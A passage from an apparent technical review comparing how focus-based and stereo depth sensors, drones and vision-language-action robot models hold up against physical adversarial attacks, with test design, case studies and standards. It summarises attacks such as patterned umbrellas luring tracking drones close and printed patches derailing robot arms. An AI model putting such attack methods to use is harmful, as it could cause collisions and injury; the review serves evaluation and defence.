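Zuo and colleagues tested robustness to smaller apertures, different focus settings and fewer pictures, but not to attacks. Narrowing the aperture from f/1.4 to f/5.6 reduced δ1 by only 5%. But their 50 mm lens is much larger than a typical robot lens, and even at f/5.6 it produces about 11 times as much blur on the sensor as the 5 mm example lens.

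*DualFocus* discusses uneven blur caused by lens imperfections, which is also a robustness problem that involves no attacker. None of these benchmarks tests depth estimation from focus, defocus or coded apertures against a deliberate attack.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have attacked focus-based and stereo depth under matched conditions. The face-recognition tests did not use matched conditions, and the studies of attacks on stereo did not include focus-based sensors.

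Even attacks on similar systems are hard to compare. He and colleagues list average shifts of about 10 m for π-Jack and 3D²Fool, 2.7 m for an added lens, and 4.7 to 7.0 m for their own scratches. They call this an order-of-magnitude comparison because the equipment, networks and methods of averaging all differed.

A fair test would need two versions, because "equal size" can mean two things. One version could compare the cues themselves, using an 18 mm wide lens and two cameras 18 mm apart, with the same focal length and pixels, so that the geometry gives both the same sensitivity to distance. The other could help a robot maker choose a product by comparing complete sensors of equal price or outside dimensions, which would usually give stereo a much wider baseline. Both versions should also match exposure time and processing power.

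The two systems also need comparable software. One comparison could pair a simple focus method, such as finding the sharpness peak, with a simple stereo method, such as block matching. Another could pair FOSSA with FoundationStereo. Both build on Depth Anything V2, so neither would gain an advantage from a better monocular model.

Both sensors should view the same scenes at the same distances, such as 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 m, with separate results for each distance. A single average could favour focus cues if most tests were close, or stereo if most were far. Errors should be in metres or inverse distance, because a one-pixel error can correspond to very different depth errors for the two sensors.

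The attacker should have the same printed area, lamp power, time with the lens, knowledge and number of trial designs against each sensor. Researchers should optimise separate attacks for each method, then test every attack on both sensors. Attacks on focus should include screens that change during a focus sweep, weak added lenses and prints with very little detail.

Some sensors will abstain by leaving a gap in the depth map. Suppose that each sensor faces 100 attacks:

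| Result | Stereo | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct distance | 72 | 36 |
| Wrong distance | 18 | 4 |
| No distance | 10 | 60 |

Focus is wrong in 10% of the cases where it gives an answer, and stereo in 20%. But focus gives the correct distance only half as often as stereo. The researchers could adjust both confidence thresholds until the sensors gave no answer equally often on ordinary scenes, then repeat the attacks. They should also report results at several thresholds, because a slow robot can tolerate more missing readings than a fast one.

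A separate test should measure false alarms in scenes without an attacker, including scenes with posters, mirrors, blank walls or regular fences. A sensor that reports an attack whenever a poster is in view would stop many flat-picture attacks but make the robot hard to use.

The number of independent trials limits how strong the conclusion can be. If none of 100 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. A hundred video frames of one poster don't count as 100 independent trials, because whatever protects the sensor in one frame will probably protect it in the next.

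## Testing the whole robot

A robot's other programs smooth the distances in a depth map, add them to a map of the surroundings, choose a route and send commands to the motors. Each program can weaken a false distance or make it last longer. Closed-loop tests include all of these steps and let the robot act on what it perceives, so an early error changes what the robot sees and does next.

### From a false distance to a collision

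Tracking software follows an object by predicting its next distance, then moving that prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. Suppose it moves the prediction one-fifth of the way, and a spoof makes an object at 20 m appear at 60 m. If nothing is moving, one false frame raises the tracked distance to 28 m, and five in a row, a sixth of a second of video, raise it to 47 m. The smoothing also slows recovery, so after five correct frames the tracked distance is still 29 m. Many trackers reject sudden jumps, which stops a crude spoof but not one that changes the distance gradually.

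Mapping software often divides the space around the robot into cells. For each depth reading, it marks the cell at the measured surface as occupied and the cells between the robot and that surface as free. A reading that overestimates the distance can therefore erase a real obstacle from the map. An underestimate adds a false obstacle, which can remain until a later reading passes through that cell.

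The planner then makes decisions, such as when to brake or which way to turn. A false distance matters only if it changes one of them. Suppose a car travels at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, towards a stationary obstacle. It needs 0.5 seconds to process the pictures and apply the brakes, then slows at 7 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v·t + v²/(2a) = 14 × 0.5 + 14²/(2 × 7) = 21 m

To leave a margin of 4 m, the planner brakes when the estimated distance falls to 25 m.

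| What the car perceives | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct distances | Stops 4 m short |
| Obstacle twice as far away as it is, until the car is 40 m from it | Stops 4 m short |
| Obstacle 36% too far away throughout | Hits it at 22 km/h |
| Obstacle vanishes for 0.5 seconds when the car is 25 m away | Hits it at 23 km/h |
| False obstacle 20 m ahead on an empty road, causing 0.5 seconds of braking | Slows from 50 to 38 km/h |

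When the car is 60 m away, doubling the distance creates a 60 m error, but this does no harm because the doubling ends before the planner has to brake. The 36% error, the largest overestimate in He and colleagues' scratch tests, is only 6.6 m when the car finally brakes, but any steady overestimate above 19% uses up the margin.

The faster a robot moves, the farther it travels during a brief error. At 14 m/s, a robot that fails to detect an obstacle for half a second travels 7 m in that time. At half that speed, it travels 3.5 m, and the same 4 m margin would prevent the crash.

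The drone simulations by Kawaoka and colleagues also show that a smaller depth error can be more dangerous than a larger one. Each flight began 5 m in front of an illusion-covered cube. At that distance, the first illusion gave a reading of 16.7 m on the 2 m cube and 8.1 m on the 20 m cube, but the drone hit only the larger cube. The researchers think it came too close to turn away, and the larger cube was too tall to fly over. The more cautious settings that avoided the crash also made the route longer.

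### Measuring what the robot does

Closed-loop tests need measures of behaviour, and each of the common ones leaves something out.

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Share of runs in which the robot completes its task | Whether a failed run ended in a crash or a safe stop |
| Collision rate | Share of runs with a collision, or collisions per kilometre | Near misses, and robots that avoid collisions by not moving |
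| Minimum clearance | Smallest true distance between robot and obstacle during a run | How fast the robot was moving at the time |
| Needless stops | Stops per hour or kilometre when the path was clear | Slowing down without stopping |
| Time to recovery | Time from the end of an attack until the robot resumes its task normally | Runs that never recover, unless testers count them separately |

*Omni-IGN* (2026), a navigation system for drones, shows why tests of the whole robot should measure more than task success. In simulated flights without an attacker, *Omni-IGN* reports distance errors of 0.14 m on average and 1.13 m at most. A flight succeeded if the drone came within 0.5 m of its goal without a collision. If the safety software could not find a safe movement in five attempts, it stopped the drone's forward motion and let it turn on the spot. A drone that kept turning would be safe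 but would fail the test, just like one that crashed.

Accuracy on recorded video can also be a poor guide to how a robot behaves in a closed loop. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that follow a person and judge distance from the size of the box that tracking software draws around that person. A patterned umbrella makes the software shrink the box to a small part of the pattern. The drone responds as if the person were moving away and flies closer until the box returns to its original size. If the attack halves the height of the box, the drone halves its distance.

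Some of the umbrellas had a nested pattern, so the box kept shrinking as the drone approached. On recorded video, the nested pattern raised the average attack score from 33.9% to 53.6%. The difference was much larger in closed-loop tests. Against two tracking networks, it brought the drone within 0.5 m in every trial, while the simpler pattern never did.

In these trials, an experimenter carried the drone instead of flying it, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 m and moving forward until the box returned to its original size. This method tests the feedback between tracking and distance, but leaves out momentum, control delays and any automatic braking.

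Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 m away. It came within 9 m in six flights and within 6 m in three, but never reached the 0.5 m crash threshold. The DJI Neo and HoverAir X1, which follow people from about 2 m, reached the threshold in six and eight flights, respectively. Because the Mini 4 Pro flew only ten times, its true crash rate could be as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

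Only one of the umbrellas fooled the commercial drones. Its average score on recorded video, against tracking networks it wasn't designed for, had been 18.2%, so a low score on video doesn't mean that a robot is safe. Attackers can also adapt to software checks. A program that tested whether the box moved like a pedestrian flagged 60.7% of the original attacks, but only 2.8% after the researchers redesigned the pattern to evade it.

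Using focus or stereo to measure the distance to the umbrella should expose this attack at close range, since neither method depends on the size of the box. The FlyTrap experiments did not test this defence.

### Simulators, test rigs and field trials

A simulator lets researchers repeat a crash hundreds of times and know the true distance to every object. In a software-in-the-loop test, the robot's control program runs on an ordinary computer connected to the simulator. A hardware-in-the-loop test uses the robot's actual controller, so it can also reveal delays and limits on processing power. The drone tests by Kawaoka and colleagues used only software.

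Zhou and colleagues first tested their DoubleStar lamp attack in simulation. They inserted false distances between the simulator and a drone's autopilot, which let them study the effect on control without reproducing the lamps. They then tested real lamps on a flying drone.

A simulation can also produce an impossible result if it leaves out part of the world. Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*, attacked software that builds a map from camera pictures while estimating the drone's position. They projected a moving black-and-white pattern onto a screen, and the software treated the pattern's movement as the drone's.

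With a real, stationary camera about a metre from the screen, the estimated position moved by up to 252 m in 30 seconds. In the closed-loop simulation, the pattern moved downwards, so the drone seemed to be rising and its controller made it descend. With a screen 9 m high and 12 m wide, the drone ended up about 70 m below its starting point.

But the drone had started on the ground and was supposed to fly at a height of 3 m, so the simulated flight must have continued far below floor level. A real drone would have crashed after a few metres. The 70 m figure shows that the control loop kept acting on the false position, but it is a poor measure of the danger. Ebine and colleagues also used a simplified flight model and did not test a commercial drone.

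A better depth cue might not stop this attack, because the mapping software could still misjudge the drone's movement even if focus or stereo measured the distance to the screen correctly. The researchers suggest adding a motion sensor or lidar, or ignoring moving objects in the picture.

The usual test rigs have a further problem with lens cues. If a rig shows the robot's camera a simulated street on a monitor, focus and stereo will both measure the distance to the monitor. Testers would have to send pictures with correctly simulated blur or disparity straight to the software, or place real objects at real distances from the camera.

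Field trials include the optics, the controller and the robot's momentum, and testers can vary each separately. For example, *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) describes flights in which an obstacle moved into a small drone's path. The researchers varied the drone's speed and how fast it processed images, which also set the stopping distance in the braking example.

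### The painted-wall road test

In March 2025, the engineer and YouTuber Mark Rober ran the best-known field test of a flat picture. He blocked a road with a wall painted to look like the road and sky behind it. A Lexus with Luminar lidar stopped in front of the wall, but a Tesla Model Y drove through it, as George (2025) reported in *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall*. ZME Science gave the Tesla's speed as 40 miles per hour (64 km/h).

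Critics objected that Rober had used Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver-assistance system, instead of the more advanced Full Self-Driving. He had also filmed several takes, and Luminar, which supplied the Lexus, promoted the video. Electrek's *Everyone's missing the point of the Tesla Vision vs. LiDAR* defended the use of Autopilot on the grounds that more Teslas have it. The article also noted that Rober said at the start of the video that he was using Autopilot, and that he later released uncut footage.

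The most serious objection was that the footage showed Autopilot switched off before the impact. According to NDTV, Rober replied that it disengaged 17 frames before the car hit the wall and that he had not touched the pedals. Electrek reported that Autopilot is known to switch itself off about a second before an unavoidable crash.

If Autopilot was on until then, the late disengagement doesn't explain the crash. At 24 to 30 frames a second, 17 frames last 0.6 to 0.7 seconds, and the car travels 10 to 13 m in that time. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, a car at this speed needs 32 m to stop, so the system should have started braking well before it switched off.

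A second test removed some of the doubts. Kyle Paul, another YouTuber, tested Full Self-Driving against a similar painted wall on a closed course. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that an older Model Y never detected the wall, and the driver had to brake on every run. A newer Cybertruck stopped by itself every time.

Cameras alone can therefore detect such a wall, at least under those conditions. But the two Teslas had different cameras, computers and software versions, so the test doesn't show why only the Cybertruck detected it. The Cybertruck might have used the edges of the wall, shadows, finer detail or how the picture changed as it approached. Neither article mentions a run at a plain wall, which would have shown whether the painting caused the Model Y to fail.

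Neither test compared focus with stereo. The 32 m stopping distance is close to the 30 m row of the earlier painted-wall example, so at this speed stereo could give the warning in time, but focus with a small lens probably could not.

OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025) classes Rober's test as a hazard rather than an incident because the car damaged only a Styrofoam wall. That is reasonable, since the test demonstrates a possible failure but a few filmed runs aren't enough to estimate how often it would occur.

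### Robots that turn pictures and instructions into actions

Vision-language-action (VLA) models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the duck in the bowl", and produce a robot's movements directly. Many have no separate depth map for testers to check, so researchers count failed tasks instead. But a failure may come from a misjudged distance, a misidentified object or some other error.

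Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, tested two of these models, Pi0 and RDT, with a patterned ball of 3 cm radius. In simulation, putting the ball in view reduced task success by 31 to 40 percentage points. In cluttered scenes, where success was only about 35% without the ball, it fell to about 2%. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) and *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) used flat printed patches against OpenVLA, a widely used open model. All three studies included tests on real robot arms.

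| Study | Test | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Pi0, average of five tasks | 60% | 28% |
| Yang and colleagues | RDT, average of five tasks | 43% | 18% |
| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks* | OpenVLA, first task | 72% | 12% |
| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks* | OpenVLA, second task | 58% | 8% |
| *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models* | OpenVLA, one task, 20 trials | 95% | 25% |

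Yang and colleagues compared the patterned ball with no ball at all, but did not report a test with a plain one. Some of the drop may therefore come from putting any unfamiliar object on the table. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) includes such a control for a flat patch. The simulated robot failed 23.5% of tasks normally, 39.5% with an ordinary picture in view and 100% with the optimised patch, so most of the increase came from the patch's design.

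The same researchers showed a printed patch to a real arm that was putting bread in a basket. The arm stopped while the patch was in view and continued when they took it away. Recovery was easy because the arm had stood still during the attack, so the bread and basket were still in place.

An attack that moves the robot's arm can make a task fail even after the attack ends. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) added a patch to a simulated robot's images, removed it after a set time and let the robot continue from wherever it had ended up. After two seconds of attack, only 36.2% of runs on a set of long tasks could still succeed.

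The size of the errors doesn't explain this result. When Wu and colleagues gave the robot equally large errors in random directions, 89.9% of runs recovered, compared with 87.0% for errors in one constant direction. The optimised patch apparently led the robot into situations that were harder to escape, such as ones where objects had been moved out of place.

The researchers trained an additional set of network weights on situations that the attack had caused. When these weights took over after 0.4 seconds, success rose from 7.7% to 47.4% with the patch still in view. Switching later helped much less, so a detector that takes two seconds to raise an alarm may be too slow even if it is accurate.

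*RobustVLA* (2025), which tests disturbances to all of a model's inputs and outputs, offers a likely reason. These models learn from fixed recordings of successful work. One wrong movement can take the robot into a situation the recordings don't cover, where further errors become more likely. In theory, the total error can then grow with the square of the task's length. *Eva-VLA* (2025), another robustness benchmark, searches for the most harmful physical changes to a scene instead of sampling typical ones, but only in simulation.

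Checking one source of information against another can work for these robots too. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models* compares the arm's position in the picture with the position measured by its joint sensors. This check detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials, and the robot completed 16 of them, compared with 5 without the defence. The check should be less useful against an attack that changes the target's apparent position but not the arm's.

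Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, trained models to resist attacks on some tasks and transferred the resulting changes to models for other tasks. On a real robot arm with printed patches in view, the average success rate rose from 20.3% to 45.8%.

### Whether more cameras or depth input help

Extra cameras help when some of them can't see the attack. In the simulations by Yang and colleagues, the ball reduced success by 31 to 40 points when all three of the robot's cameras could see it, and by 14 to 19 points when only one could. The wrist cameras were more sensitive to the attack than the overhead one, probably because they give the most useful view for grasping. But every robot in this comparison had three cameras, so the results don't show whether three cameras are safer than one.

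Attackers can also design for several views. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) presents a patch optimised for two camera views at once and tested on five robot models in closed-loop simulations or trials. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes a patterned object that keeps working as a wrist camera moves around it and can draw the arm towards itself instead of the intended target.

An added camera can become a weakness even without an attacker. *WARP-VLA* (2026) reports that the average success rate of a model called π0.5 dropped to 39.2% when the wrist camera was moved from its usual position. The model had learned to rely on that view and could not compensate with the external camera.

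The evidence for depth input is promising but indirect. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) compares a robot controller that uses colour images with one that uses only the 3D positions of points. Changes in the scene's appearance clearly reduced the first controller's success but did not affect the second's. *ARGUS* (2026) notes that depth-based controllers often cope better with a changed viewpoint, although depth sensors vary in quality.

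In the *RoboManipBaselines* tests, a stereo camera produced false points in empty space, while a time-of-flight camera gave a cleaner result. Over 40 runs with each camera, this difference strongly affected task success. A depth-based controller should ignore a harmless printed texture, but it will act on false points from a spoofed sensor. Xing and colleagues' patch disrupted the same kind of stereo camera.

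None of these attack studies compares the same robot with and without depth input. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks* used a RealSense stereo depth camera but took only colour images from it. Repeating that test with the depth map switched on would be a simple way to find out whether depth input helps.

### What standards and laws require

Safety rules treat a broken sensor, a sensor that works but performs poorly, and a deliberate attack as separate problems. A painted wall can fall outside all three categories, because nothing in the car is broken and nobody has hacked it.

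| Rule | What it deals with | Deliberate physical spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| IEC TS 61496-4-2 and 4-3 | Cameras that protect people from machinery | Not addressed as an attack |
| ISO 26262 | Faults in vehicle electronics | Not covered |
| ISO 21448 | Vehicle systems that work as designed but not well enough | Security threats excluded |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Vehicle cybersecurity | Possible, if the maker's threat analysis includes it |
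| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity in vehicle approval | Partly covered |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety of machinery, including many robots | Covered where an attack is reasonably foreseeable |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Covers inputs designed to make a model err |

Part 4-3 of the IEC series is the closest thing to a safety standard for stereo depth sensing. It applies to stereo cameras that stop a machine when a person enters a protected area, and it sets requirements for detecting people, responding to internal faults and coping with interference such as ambient light. Part 4-2 applies to cameras that detect a person when the person blocks a known background pattern. The series has no part for depth from focus, defocus or coded apertures, so the maker of such a sensor would have to build a safety case from more general standards.

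For road vehicles, which standard applies depends on the cause of the error. An electronic failure in a lens's focusing falls under ISO 26262. A camera that misjudges an ordinary mural falls under ISO 21448, which covers the limits of systems that are working correctly. If someone paints the mural to cause a crash, it becomes a security problem under ISO/SAE 21434, which requires manufacturers to analyse threats but doesn't prescribe a test with posters, lamps or patches.

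UN Regulation 155 is binding in places that use it for vehicle approval, including the EU and Japan but not the United States. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. Aiming a lamp at a camera is a similar attack, but the list doesn't include false depth specifically.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, addresses attacks more directly by requiring control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard, where the circumstances and risks make this appropriate. That wording is broad enough to cover attacks that use a printed pattern or a lamp, but makers still have to decide which attacks are foreseeable.

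As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, makers must address specific attacks, including adversarial examples. Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements for AI built into products until August 2028 at the latest.

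None of these rules sets a maximum depth error under attack or a number of trials a robot must pass. A maker could therefore meet a general duty to resist interference by testing its robot with anything from a few edited pictures to hundreds of closed-loop runs against an adaptive attacker.
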